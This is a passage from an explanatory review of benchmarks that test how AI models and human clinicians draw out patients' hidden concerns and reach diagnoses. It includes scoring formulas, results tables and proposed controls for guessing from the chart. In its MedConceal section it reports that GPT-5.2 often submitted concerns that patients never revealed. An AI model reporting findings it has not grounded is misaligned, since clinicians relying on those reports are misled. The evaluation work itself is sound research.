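| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 64.0% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.8% | 61.6% | 43% |
| GLM-5 | 87.1% | 64.8% | 25% |
| Ministral3-8B | 84.3% | 51.7% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.9% | 37.0% | 10% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.6% | 15.1% | 3% |

Every model scored higher for finding evidence than for using it, and the smallest models ignored many of the passages they retrieved. Ignoring a retrieved passage is like dropping a patient's concern.

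These scores do not identify lucky diagnoses, however, because they are separate averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got half the cases right, but the table doesn't show whether those were the cases where it used the evidence. Comparing a reveal rate with an ordinary recall has the same problem, because both could be fairly high even if the clinician drew out one set of concerns and reported a different set.

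The cognition score also depends on wording. When Llama3.1-8B received the whole JAMA case at once, it scored 63.8% for cognition and got 17% of the diagnoses right on a multiple-choice version. When it had to query the record, cognition fell to 15.1%, but multiple-choice accuracy rose to 31%. Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher cognition score to copying, since a model that has the full text often repeats passages from it, and this can raise a score based on matching text. An evaluator who searched a clinician's findings for the patient's own words would also reward copying.

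*EviDx* also measures evidence during the case to stop a model from guessing. When the model tries to finish, a monitoring program checks how uncertain the model is between diagnoses and what share of the record's sections it has opened. If the uncertainty is too high or the share too low, the model has to continue. In one case of intestinal bleeding, Ministral3-8B tried to stop after a misleading negative scan. The program made it continue, and it reached the right diagnosis. Across the 100 JAMA cases, the check raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of correct diagnoses from 46% to 50% and GPT-5.2's from 40% to 44%. Opening a section counts even if it yields no useful information, so the share measures how widely the model searched.

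### Withholding credit for a lucky diagnosis

A *Reliability Score* gives credit only when the diagnosis is right and the model has also asked about enough relevant symptoms. Macherla, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *MDDial*, introduced a version for dialogues that they had generated from templates, covering 12 diseases. They first calculate a symptom score:

S = C × (relevant symptoms asked about) ÷ (sentences in the model's dialogue)

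C is a penalty for differences in length between the model's dialogue and the original, calculated as the length of the shorter dialogue divided by the length of the longer. The model scores 1 for the case if its diagnosis is correct and S reaches a chosen threshold, and 0 otherwise.

The two language models tested were small and are now long out of date. The better one, DialoGPT, named the right disease in 47.5% of dialogues, but its reliability at a threshold of 0.5 was below 0.2, so well over half of its correct diagnoses got no credit. Some of those may not have been lucky guesses. If the original dialogue has 6 sentences and the model's has 12, of which 8 ask about relevant symptoms, C is 0.5 and S is 0.33. The model fails because its dialogue is too long, even though it asked eight relevant questions.

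In *MTDiag*, Chouayfati and colleagues weight each symptom by how often it occurs in the disease. The weights come from a medical database and run from 1.0 for a symptom that is always present to 0.1 for a very rare one. A symptom that does not belong to the disease earns nothing. A correct diagnosis gets credit only if the total symptom score passes a minimum. *MTDiag* calls a correct diagnosis reached without enough evidence a *diagnostic hallucination*, and calls settling on any diagnosis too early, right or wrong, *premature closure*.

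In their example, a patient has had a headache for three weeks because of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness if untreated. One model asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain and changes in vision, and gets the diagnosis right. Another asks about stress, screen time, water intake and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache. A third model that asked those four questions and then answered "giant cell arteritis" would be as accurate as the first, but its Reliability Score would be zero.

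Chouayfati and colleagues have not yet tested any models with this score, so the number of correct diagnoses it would reject is unknown. The weights may also be a problem because they favor symptoms that are common in a disease. Those symptoms may be common in many other diseases too, while a rarer symptom that gets less weight may be enough to confirm the diagnosis.

Both versions give credit for asking, so a model that asks about jaw pain earns the points even if the patient says no. This makes sense for diagnosis, where a "no" is informative, but applied to hidden concerns it would measure asking rather than disclosure. If Dr Brook asked Mr Hale whether money was tight, heard that it wasn't, and reported the worry anyway, her finding would count as supported under a Reliability Score.

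### Scoring the evidence for any diagnosis, right or wrong

Shin and colleagues, whose *DIPSY* benchmark simulates psychiatric interviews, keep support and correctness apart. Their *Diagnostic Evidence Sufficiency* (DES) measures how much of the evidence required for a disorder the doctor model has collected. The disorder in question is the one the doctor named, even if the patient has a different one. A judge model lists the symptoms that the patient confirmed, and the symptom score counts necessary ones double:

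S = (2 × necessary symptoms confirmed + optional symptoms confirmed) ÷ (2 × all necessary symptoms + all optional symptoms)

Every other requirement, such as how long the symptoms have lasted or whether they interfere with daily life, scores 1 or 0. DES is the average of S and these scores. Suppose a disorder has two necessary symptoms, four optional ones and two other requirements. The patient confirms both necessary symptoms and one optional one, so S is 0.625. The doctor records how long the symptoms have lasted but not how they affect daily life. DES is then (0.625 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.54. Shin and colleagues count a diagnosis as supported if DES is at least 0.5.

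The table shows results with GPT 5.6 Terra as both patient and judge.

| Doctor model | DES | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.73 | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.69 | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.67 | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 41.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.58 | 46.1% |

Llama 3.3 70B collected nearly as much support for its diagnoses as Gemini 3.8 Flash but was right far less often. Llama's diagnosis was wrong but supported in 30% of its interviews, and Qwen3 235B's was in 19%. Correct diagnoses without enough support were relatively uncommon.

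A wrong diagnosis can get a perfect DES, as happened in one of Qwen3 235B's interviews. The patient had bipolar II disorder, in which depression alternates with spells of raised mood and energy. By the seventh turn, the model was considering only major depression. Two turns later, the patient described taking on extra work and messaging people with ideas unprompted, which suggested such a spell. The model kept asking about depression and diagnosed major depression. Its DES was 1.00 because it had gathered all the evidence that diagnosis required, even though it ignored the evidence against it.

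A weakness of DES that matters more for detecting guesses is that the judge checks only symptoms against what the patient said. It checks the other requirements against a checklist that the doctor model fills in afterwards. A model that ticks "lasted long enough" without having asked makes an error of commission that raises its DES. In the example above, a doctor who confirmed no symptoms but ticked both boxes would have a DES of (0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67, and the diagnosis would count as supported. Shin and colleagues compared two of their other measures with psychiatrists' ratings, but not DES.

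### Hints that fall short of disclosure

The measures differ in what they accept as evidence and in whether the answer must also be right.

| Measure | What counts as evidence | Must the answer be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Process-grounded precision and recall | The reveal record lists the concern as revealed | Yes |
| Acquisition (*EviDx*) | The model retrieved the passage | No |
| Cognition (*EviDx*) | The model used the passage in its reasoning | No |
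| Reliability Score (*MTDiag*) | The model asked about enough of the disease's symptoms | Yes |
| DES (*DIPSY*) | The patient confirmed symptoms, and the doctor's checklist covers the rest | No |

The diagnostic measures allow for partial evidence, whereas the process-grounded ones treat a concern as either revealed or not. The difference matters when a patient only hints at a concern. Suppose Mr Hale tells Dr Brook that he takes his tablets every other day and asks whether they come in smaller boxes, but never mentions money. If she reports a worry about cost, she is relying on what he said as well as on the chart. A diagnostic measure might count his hints as enough support. If the reveal record still lists the worry as hidden, process-grounded precision scores her report no higher than a guess from the chart alone.

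An evaluator could add a middle grade for findings that rest on such hints. Someone would have to decide which hints are strong enough, just as Chouayfati and colleagues and Shin and colleagues have to choose a threshold. The grade would also give partial credit to a clinician who heard a hint but did not follow it up. The strict rule is hard on Dr Brook, but she could have earned full credit by asking the patient one more question.

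## What did clinicians and AI systems score?

In *MedConceal* interviews of about eight turns, human clinicians drew out slightly more hidden concerns than any of the five AI systems, but left at least a quarter of those concerns out of their reports. One AI system often reported concerns that its patients had not revealed, while others drew out many concerns but reported almost none of them.

### The clinicians and the AI systems

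Han and colleagues recruited 159 clinicians through Prolific, an online service that finds participants for studies, and filtered for medical jobs and fluent English. Each clinician read a patient's chart and then interviewed the patient by text chat, with the chart still on screen and a ten-minute countdown running. The researchers asked them to behave as they would at work. The clinicians carried out 300 interviews for each of the two tasks, about two per clinician per task, and the interviews averaged 8.2 turns.

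The clinicians' average age was 31, and 65% had one to five years of experience. Of those whose job is on record, 42% were general doctors without a specialty and 15% were family doctors. The largest groups lived in Egypt (24%), the United Kingdom (20%) and the United States (12%). None gave gastroenterology as their job, although it is the most common named specialty among the cases.

Han and colleagues therefore treat the clinicians' scores as a reference, not as an upper limit on what experts can do. A doctor who has spent years breaking bad news might do much better, and these clinicians might have done better in person and without a countdown. Within the sample, though, the reveal rate was almost the same for clinicians with up to five years of experience (0.559) and those with more (0.556).

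The AI systems received the same charts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are general-purpose commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Qwen-3.5-9B is a much smaller general model, and Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B (OpenBioLLM) is a small model adapted for medicine. Doctor-R1 learned to ask clinical questions through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Each system interviewed every patient twice, first for exactly eight turns and then for up to 20. In the second interview, it could choose to stop after the fifth turn.

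The AI systems' eight-turn interviews are only roughly comparable to the clinicians' interviews. Clinicians could take 12 turns if they needed them, but the AI systems had to stop at eight. However, the AI systems had no countdown and wrote more per turn. Claude averaged 68 words and GPT-5.2 averaged 51, compared with 24 for the clinicians, who often spent their first turns on greetings.

### The scores

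The table gives the fine-grained scores, pooled over the 300 patients. The last column is the number of findings submitted for each gold concern.

| Interviewer | Average turns | Reveal rate | Precision | Recall | F1 | MBNR | Findings per concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 8.2 | 0.558 | 0.721 | 0.411 | 0.523 | 0.227 | 0.57 |
| Clinicians, with reports by Claude | 8.2 | 0.558 | 0.504 | 0.646 | 0.567 | 0.257 | 1.28 |
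| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 0.522 | 0.494 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.270 | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.7 | 0.542 | 0.470 | 0.555 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 0.247 | 0.592 | 0.411 | 0.485 | 0.540 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.7 | 0.252 | 0.613 | 0.440 | 0.512 | 0.533 | 0.72 |
| Doctor-R1 | 8 | 0.348 | 0.534 | 0.451 | 0.489 | 0.397 | 0.84 |
| Doctor-R1 | 18.1 | 0.762 | 0.616 | 0.205 | 0.308 | 0.087 | 0.33 |
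| Qwen-3.5-9B | 8 | 0.431 | 0.740 | 0.111 | 0.193 | 0.057 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 19.4 | 0.934 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.006 | 0.63 |
| OpenBioLLM | 8 | 0.520 | 0.633 | 0.081 | 0.143 | 0.003 | 0.13 |
| OpenBioLLM | 15.5 | 0.944 | 0.490 | 0.471 | 0.480 | 0.013 | 0.96 |

At about eight turns, the clinicians, Claude, Doctor-R1 and GPT-5.2 all have an F1 close to 0.5. GPT-5.2 and the clinicians have the same recall, 0.411. But the clinicians' patients revealed 56% of their concerns, and GPT-5.2's revealed 25%. GPT-5.2's MBNR is also more than twice the clinicians'. Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2's findings come more from inference after the interview than from what patients disclosed. If the reveal record is right, GPT-5.2 usually did what Dr Brook did.

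Longer interviews didn't change this. GPT-5.2 stopped after 11.7 turns on average, and its reveal rate rose by only 0.005. A language-model judge rated its empathy in the eight-turn interviews at 1.88 out of 2, compared with 1.26 for the clinicians. The clinicians had the lowest empathy rating but the highest reveal rate.

OpenBioLLM had the opposite problem. In eight turns, its patients revealed 52% of their concerns, about as many as Claude's. But its recall was 0.081, mainly because it submitted only about one finding for every eight concerns. Most of those findings were correct. At this length, its reports are the worst of any system's, although its reveal rate is nearly the highest among the AI interviewers.

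The clinicians also reported few concerns, though far more than OpenBioLLM, and the ones they reported were usually correct. Their precision, averaged per patient, was 0.125 higher (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.169) than the best AI result at either interview length, which was GPT-5.2's in the longer interviews. But if the reveal rate and recall count the same concerns, patients revealed 56 of every 100 gold concerns and the clinicians correctly reported 41, so the clinicians left out at least 15 that patients had revealed. They filled in the form on the same page as the countdown, and some may have run short of time.

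More turns raised the reveal rate sharply for Doctor-R1, Qwen and OpenBioLLM, but only OpenBioLLM's reports improved. Doctor-R1's patients revealed more than twice as many concerns, but its recall fell by more than half because it submitted far fewer findings. Qwen submitted four times as many findings per concern, and nine in ten were wrong. Its patients revealed 93% of their concerns, but it correctly reported only 6%. OpenBioLLM's recall rose from 0.081 to 0.471, although all three models are small and small models may summarise long transcripts badly.

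The ranking changes under coarse scoring, which checks only the category of each finding. At eight turns, Doctor-R1 has the highest coarse F1, at 0.670, compared with 0.574 for the clinicians. The text of Han and colleagues' paper reports a coarse F1 of 0.688 for OpenBioLLM at eight turns, but their table lists that figure under the longer interviews. The table must be right, because OpenBioLLM's eight-turn coarse precision of 0.891 and recall of 0.114 give an F1 of only 0.20.

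### The same interviews with a different reporter

An interviewer's score depends on both drawing concerns out and writing them down. Han and colleagues separated these skills by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new reports on the clinicians' interviews. The interviews themselves stayed the same, so any change in the score comes from the reporter.

The next table converts the pooled scores into findings per 100 gold concerns and adds Claude's reports on its own eight-turn interviews.

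| Who interviewed | Who reported | Findings | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Clinicians | 57 | 41 | 16 |
| Clinicians | Claude | 128 | 65 | 64 |
| Claude | Claude | 104 | 51 | 53 |

(Correct and wrong findings may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

For every 100 concerns, Claude correctly named 24 more than the clinicians did from the same interviews, but it also reported 48 more wrong findings. Claude's F1 score was 0.567 and the clinicians' was 0.523, so by that measure Claude wrote the better reports. A doctor who had to act on them might disagree, because half of Claude's findings were wrong and the doctor would have to work out which ones.

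Patients must have revealed some of the 24 extra concerns that clinicians then dropped, but this can't account for all 24. Claude correctly named 65 concerns per 100, and the record lists only 56 as revealed, so at least nine were either guesses or unrecorded disclosures. MBNR rose only from 0.227 to 0.257, or about nine more interviews out of 300, but that small rise doesn't rule out more guessing in interviews where the patient had revealed something.

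The swap also allows a fairer comparison of the interviewers, because Claude was the reporter both times. Recall, averaged per patient, was 0.649 for the clinicians' interviews and 0.515 for Claude's. Han and colleagues put the confidence interval for the difference at 0.101 to 0.167. This is the study's best evidence that the clinicians interviewed better than Claude, although some clinicians had more than eight turns.

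The interviewer and the reporter both affect the scores, and which matters more depends on the measure. Changing the reporter moved recall by 0.235, while changing the interviewer moved it by 0.133. For F1, the interviewer made the larger difference (0.064 against 0.044). Clinicians did not report on Claude's interviews, so that combination is missing. It would also help to have Claude report on Doctor-R1's longer interviews, where patients revealed 76% of their concerns and Doctor-R1 correctly reported 21%.

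Other clinicians have shown similar caution. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians and a language model interviewed simulated psychiatric patients and then filled in an evaluation form. The clinicians left 50% of the fields as unclear or not addressed, and the model left 22%. The researchers conclude that clinicians were more likely to withhold judgement when the patient had not made something clear. But the model conducted its own interviews, so the gap may also reflect its covering more topics. *MedConceal*'s swap avoids that problem because both reporters worked from the same conversations.

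### How firm is the lead in reveal rate?

Clinicians had the highest reveal rate at about eight turns, 0.558, and Claude had the highest of the AI systems, 0.522. Han and colleagues published significance tests for precision, recall and F1 on this task, but not for the 0.036 difference in reveal rate.

The lead of 0.036 in the first task could well be chance. In the second task, the confidence interval for a difference in reveal rates extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate. The interval should be narrower in the first task because each patient has several concerns. But a patient's concerns tend to open together, since the same turns count towards all of them, and this limits the narrowing. The lead is also only a fifth of the gap between clinicians who are native English speakers and those who are not.

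Two other results favour the clinicians. At eight turns, they outscored the strongest AI system in three of the four categories of concern, even though Han and colleagues picked that system separately for each category. With Claude as the reporter, the gap in recall is nearly four times the gap in reveal rate, so the clinicians' transcripts may contain clearer disclosures than the record shows.

More serious concerns were no harder for clinicians to draw out. Their reveal rate was 0.601 for patients whose primary concern was rated highly severe by a language model, and 0.541 for those whose concern was rated moderate. This probably reflects the simulator more than the clinicians. Its formula adjusts for the category of a concern but not its severity, so a simulated patient doesn't guard a severe concern more closely than a moderate one.

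### Guiding the patient to a plan

In the second task, the interviewer guides the patient towards a set plan and succeeds if the simulator marks the patient's primary concern as addressed. The clinicians again had ten minutes and no fixed number of turns. The last column repeats the reveal rates from the longer interviews in the first task.

| Interviewer | Success, 8 turns | Success, up to 20 turns | Reveal rate, up to 20 turns | Reveal rate in the first task |
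|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 0.427 | 0.487 | 0.558 |
| Doctor-R1 | 0.150 | 0.427 | 0.437 | 0.762 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.293 | 0.333 | 0.337 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.077 | 0.126 | 0.140 | 0.252 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.030 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.934 |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.944 |

Success depends mostly on getting the patient to reveal the concern, and the AI systems mostly failed because they didn't. Once a patient had revealed it, the systems nearly always addressed it in the longer interviews, and the clinicians did so 88% of the time.

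OpenBioLLM's reveal rate fell from 0.944 in the first task to 0.040 in the second, and Qwen's fell almost as far. The clinicians' rate changed much less. The rate covers all of a patient's concerns in one task and a single concern in the other, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large drop. More likely, an interviewer that already has a plan to promote argues for it instead of asking questions. In Qwen's eight-turn interviews, 42% of its turns also asked about the benchmark's categories by name, which earns no credit from the simulator.

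With up to 20 turns, Doctor-R1 matched the clinicians' success rate of 0.427. However, the width of the confidence interval for the difference in their reveal rates implies that only one of the two drew out the concern in nearly half of the cases. Doctor-R1 was also slower, taking an average of 11.2 turns to address the concern in successful interviews, compared with 7.1 for the clinicians.

Han and colleagues analysed individual cases and found that Doctor-R1 gave plans before probing for the patient's concern. Good advice does not count as a success if it comes before the patient has revealed the concern. A doctor who begins by explaining to Mr Hale why he should take his tablets every day may be clear, kind and medically correct but not know that he can't afford them.

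In the comparison at eight turns, the clinicians' success rate was 0.134 higher than Claude's (confidence interval 0.060 to 0.203). Part of that lead comes from the clinicians being free to continue, since their success rate rose from 0.393 to 0.427 between turns 12 and 20. Han and colleagues also had a language model screen 100 of the clinicians' consultations and 100 of Doctor-R1's for clearly harmful advice. It flagged three of the clinicians' and one of Doctor-R1's, too few to rank them.

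Doctor-R1's published eight-turn reveal rate for this task, 0.348, is probably a copying error. It is identical to Doctor-R1's rate in the first task, and it conflicts with the significance test for the clinicians' lead over the best AI system. That test result fits a best AI rate of about 0.313, which is Claude's, so Doctor-R1's true rate must be lower than that.

### Newer models

These scores are for models that their developers have since replaced. OpenAI has released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra since GPT-5.2, and Anthropic has followed Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and the larger Opus 5 and 5.5. OpenBioLLM dates from 2024. Han and colleagues have not published results for the newer commercial models, so the closest evidence comes from benchmarks of diagnostic interviewing.

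In *KlinikeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians. Each model questions a simulated patient, orders tests through software tools and records a diagnosis. For each case, the clinicians listed topics, typically four, that the model must ask about. A language-model judge checks whether the model raised each one. To pass a case, a model must raise every topic, use every required tool correctly and get the diagnosis right.

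| Model | Required topics raised | Correct diagnoses | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7% | 82.3% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.1% | 87.4% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.9% | 90.7% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.4% | 90.7% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.1% | 74.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.5% | 80.2% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.8% | 86.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 87.4% | 24.3% |

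Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the only model in both *KlinikeBench* and *MedConceal*. Its successor, Sonnet 5, raised more of the required topics and made more correct diagnoses. But newer models don't always raise more topics. GPT-4.1, one of the oldest models tested, raised slightly more than GPT-6 Astra, although it was much worse at diagnosis.

Like the Reliability Score, Fang and colleagues' topic score rewards asking rather than disclosure, and it gives no credit for information the patient volunteers. The results depend on which model plays the patient. On a subset of 50 cases, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 8% when GPT-5.4-mini played the patient and 24% when the larger GPT-5.4 did.

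Shin and colleagues' psychiatric interviews come closer to a test of elicitation, because their simulated patient discloses only a little at a time. The researchers also score each question. A question earns up to one point for asking about symptoms that help distinguish between the disorders the model is considering, or that are required to diagnose one of them. Repeating a question the patient has already answered earns nothing. The score correlated at 0.46 with two psychiatrists' ratings of the questions, so it is a rough guide to their quality.

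| Doctor model | Average turns | Question score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.3 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.4 | 0.47 |
| GPT 5.4 | 15.1 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.5 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4 | 0.24 |

As in *MedConceal*, a long interview was not a sign of a good one. GPT 5.4 took twice as many turns as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but their diagnoses were about equally accurate. Llama 3.3 70B used nearly all of its 20 turns and asked the least useful questions. GPT 5.4's interviews shortened to 10.6 turns when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT 5.6 Terra as both patient and judge.

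Shin and colleagues' patients don't need coaxing, however, so a blunt question works as well as a tactful one. These results show that recent models differ in how well they choose questions, but not whether any of them would get a reluctant patient to talk about money more often than GPT-5.2 did.

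## How much can be guessed without asking the patient?

A doctor who has read only the chart can often guess a patient's worry correctly. How often depends on what the chart contains and how precisely the doctor has to describe the worry. Han and colleagues have not measured how often such guesses are correct for *MedConceal*, but researchers who test AI systems on diagnosis have run some of the experiments needed to measure it.

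### What a chart gives away

A patient's age, illness and treatment make some worries more likely than others. A man waiting for a colonoscopy may well be embarrassed or afraid of cancer, and a retired woman with five prescriptions may well find them expensive. *MedConceal*'s charts include the reason for the visit and the medical history, which is enough for many guesses like these. The human clinicians also knew that every patient had more than one hidden concern, so they did not have to consider whether a patient had none.

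A category is even easier to guess than a specific concern, because there are only four categories and fear is common among people who are ill. The human clinicians and all five AI systems had higher F1 scores for categories than for specific concerns. A misconception is a good first guess in the intervention task, because Han and colleagues chose its cases from conversations about end-of-life care or about misinformation and distrust.

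The charts may also contain hints that a real chart would lack. Annotators took each chart and its hidden concerns from the same Reddit thread, so an annotator could have read what the patient was worried about before describing him.

*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) measured a similar leak for diagnoses. The study gave four language models several descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients at a US hospital. The models chose from 50 groups of diagnoses without asking any questions, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

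| What the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% |
| Record from arrival, with vital signs and past illnesses | 25.4% |
| Summary in the style of a benchmark case, written with hindsight | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Two facts about a patient were enough to make a quarter of the diagnoses. Benchmark-style summaries added 14 points. That gap stayed the same when Zhu and colleagues deleted the names of diagnoses from every description. Words such as "melena" (black, tarry stools) still pointed to bleeding in the gut. Likewise, deleting "can't afford his tablets" from Mr Hale's chart would leave the lost job and the late prescription as clues.

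Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The hospital's data don't include what patients told the doctors on arrival, and a doctor could have learned some of the extra details by asking.

### The same problem in language tests

Language researchers encountered this problem in 2018. In a language-inference test, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Several teams trained models on the second sentence alone. On one widely used dataset, a simple classifier got about two-thirds of the answers right, compared with a third for random guessing. The people who wrote the contradicting sentences had often used words such as "nobody" and "never", so the classifier could recognise a contradiction without seeing the first sentence.

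Test designers responded by reporting a model's score on half the input beside its score on the full input, and by separating out the harder items that could not be solved from half the input. They also wrote new items on which relying on half the input gives the wrong answer, including pairs of nearly identical items with different answers. A benchmark of hidden concerns could use all of these methods by treating the patient's chart, without the conversation, as half the input.

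### Right answers from few facts

*EviMed* shows how well a model can do even when its questioning is incomplete. Its simulated patient answers each question with at most two relevant facts. Long and colleagues took 200 cases from each of five collections: exam-style cases, skin conditions, difficult case reports, rare diseases and hospital records. Exam-style cases contain about 28 single facts (*atomic facts*) on average, 15 available from the patient and 13 from tests. Rare-disease cases contain about 35.

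The benchmark's score for questioning, the *Information Coverage Rate*, compares the set of facts the model collected (Ê) with the set of relevant facts in the case (E):

Information Coverage Rate = |Ê ∩ E| ÷ |E|

Ten models each diagnosed the cases twice, first from the full record and then by interview, with up to 16 turns to ask questions and request tests. The table gives the results for two of the five collections. "Full" and "Interview" are the shares of correct diagnoses, and "Coverage" is the Information Coverage Rate in the interviews.

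| Model | Exam-style: Full | Coverage | Interview | Rare diseases: Full | Coverage | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 31.3% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 42.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.0% | 33.0% | 61.0% | 68.0% | 35.7% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 92.5% | 44.3% | 70.5% | 61.5% | 49.1% | 24.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 86.0% | 36.6% | 72.0% | 59.0% | 37.8% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.5% | 41.7% | 54.0% | 32.0% | 41.6% | 10.5% |
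| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.5% | 37.3% | 52.0% | 29.0% | 43.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 19.5% | 41.2% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% | 43.7% | 35.5% | 9.5% | 35.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 47.8% | 57.5% | 23.0% | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| Meditron3-8B | 68.0% | 28.7% | 20.5% | 25.5% | 23.2% | 2.5% |

Across all five collections, interviewing lowered the models' diagnostic accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. But models that collected more facts did not always diagnose more accurately. On exam-style cases, GPT-5 collected less than a third of the facts and was right 78.0% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B collected nearly half and was right 57.5% of the time.

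GPT-5 may have guessed many of these diagnoses, but it may also have asked good questions. Its coverage amounts to about nine facts per case, which can be enough for a diagnosis if they are well chosen. The coverage rate counts a decisive symptom and an irrelevant normal test result equally, so it can't distinguish a short, well-targeted interview from a lucky guess. Some of the exam cases could also have been in GPT-5's training data.

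GPT-5's results on rare diseases may partly reflect guessing. It collected more of the facts there, yet its success in interviews was 37.0%, 41 points lower than in the other collection, as one would expect of a model that relies on what is typical. But rare diseases are harder even with all the facts. GPT-5's success also fell by 22.5 points when it had the full record, so the difficulty of the cases could explain about half of the fall in interviews. To isolate guessing, Long and colleagues would have to make each model commit to a diagnosis before its first question, and their main results include no such run.

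In *REFINE*, their remedy for thin questioning, one component proposes a diagnosis from the facts collected so far, and another checks whether those facts support it. If they don't, the model questions the patient further, using a list of what is missing. On rare diseases, this raised GPT-5-mini's coverage from 35.7% to 51.8% and its success from 15.5% to 32.0%. However, having the model summarise the whole conversation before diagnosing raised its success to 30.5%, so the check may add little. Dividing the work between two models raised success further, to 46.5%, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B asking the questions and GPT-5-mini doing the reasoning and checking.

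### What the interview failed to find

Newer models also diagnose less accurately when they have to ask for information. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated visits. The doctor model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint, then has up to 50 turns to question the patient and request results. For comparison, each model also diagnosed every case with all of that information supplied at the start. In a further test, the models diagnosed from the interviews conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the most successful interviewer.

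| Model | All information | Own interview | GLM's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

Every model lost between 24.8 and 36.5 points by conducting its own interview. GPT-6 Luna was the best at diagnosis with all the information, but only third when it had to ask for it. With GLM's interviews, the three weakest models roughly doubled their success, so much of their trouble lay in what they had asked. (These figures include partly correct diagnoses. GLM's interviews led it to a fully correct one in 36.6% of cases.)

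Each model's score with all the information is its ceiling. Its floor would be its score with only the opening sentence, but the main results don't include that run. GLM's questions and tests added 34 points if it could diagnose 20% of the cases from that sentence, and 9 points if it could diagnose 45%.

### Three controls for hidden concerns

A *control* here is a run that removes or changes the dialogue, so any remaining success must come from something other than the original dialogue. In the simplest control, a *chart-only run*, the evaluator gives the AI system the chart without any dialogue and asks for findings in the usual format.

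Suppose that a system recovers 35% of the gold concerns from the chart alone and 50% after interviewing the patients. The dialogue has added 15 points out of the 65 that were still available:

(0.50 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35) = 0.23

The corrected score is therefore 23%, less than half of the original. It can also be negative. A system that recovered only 30% after the interview, perhaps because it had dropped correct guesses that the patients didn't confirm, would score −8%.

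The correction applies to the system's results as a whole, so it can't show which findings the system elicited. One clinician might draw out 50 of every 100 concerns, including 35 that she could have guessed. Another might guess those 35 and draw out 15 others. Both score 0.23, although the first clinician elicited everything she reported. The evaluator needs the reveal record to tell them apart. The system should also submit about the same number of findings in both runs, because a longer list of guesses raises recall by chance.

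*MedConceal* instructs its matcher not to credit a concern that the patient never stated. A chart-only run has no dialogue, so every system would score zero if the matcher followed this instruction perfectly. An evaluator could score the findings on meaning alone to measure how much a system can guess, then score them again under the usual instructions to measure how often the matcher credits a guess by mistake.

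A *swapped dialogue* checks whether the system's findings depend on what the patient said. The evaluator pairs Mr Hale's chart with an interview from someone else, perhaps a woman who is frightened of an operation. If the system still reports that he can't afford his tablets, it got that from the chart. Unlike a chart-only run, this control keeps the input's usual length and form, so the system is less likely to change its behaviour because something is missing. The two patients must not share a concern, or a correct reading of the wrong interview would count as a guess. Their ages and illnesses should be similar enough that the mismatch isn't obvious.

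*Paired cases* are the strongest control because the system conducts a real interview both times. Suppose a second Mr Hale has the same chart and can afford his tablets, but skips them because he is applying for driving jobs and fears fainting at the wheel.

| | Mr Hale who can't afford his tablets | Mr Hale who fears fainting | Both right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Amin, who draws out the reason | Reports cost: right | Reports fear of fainting: right | Yes |
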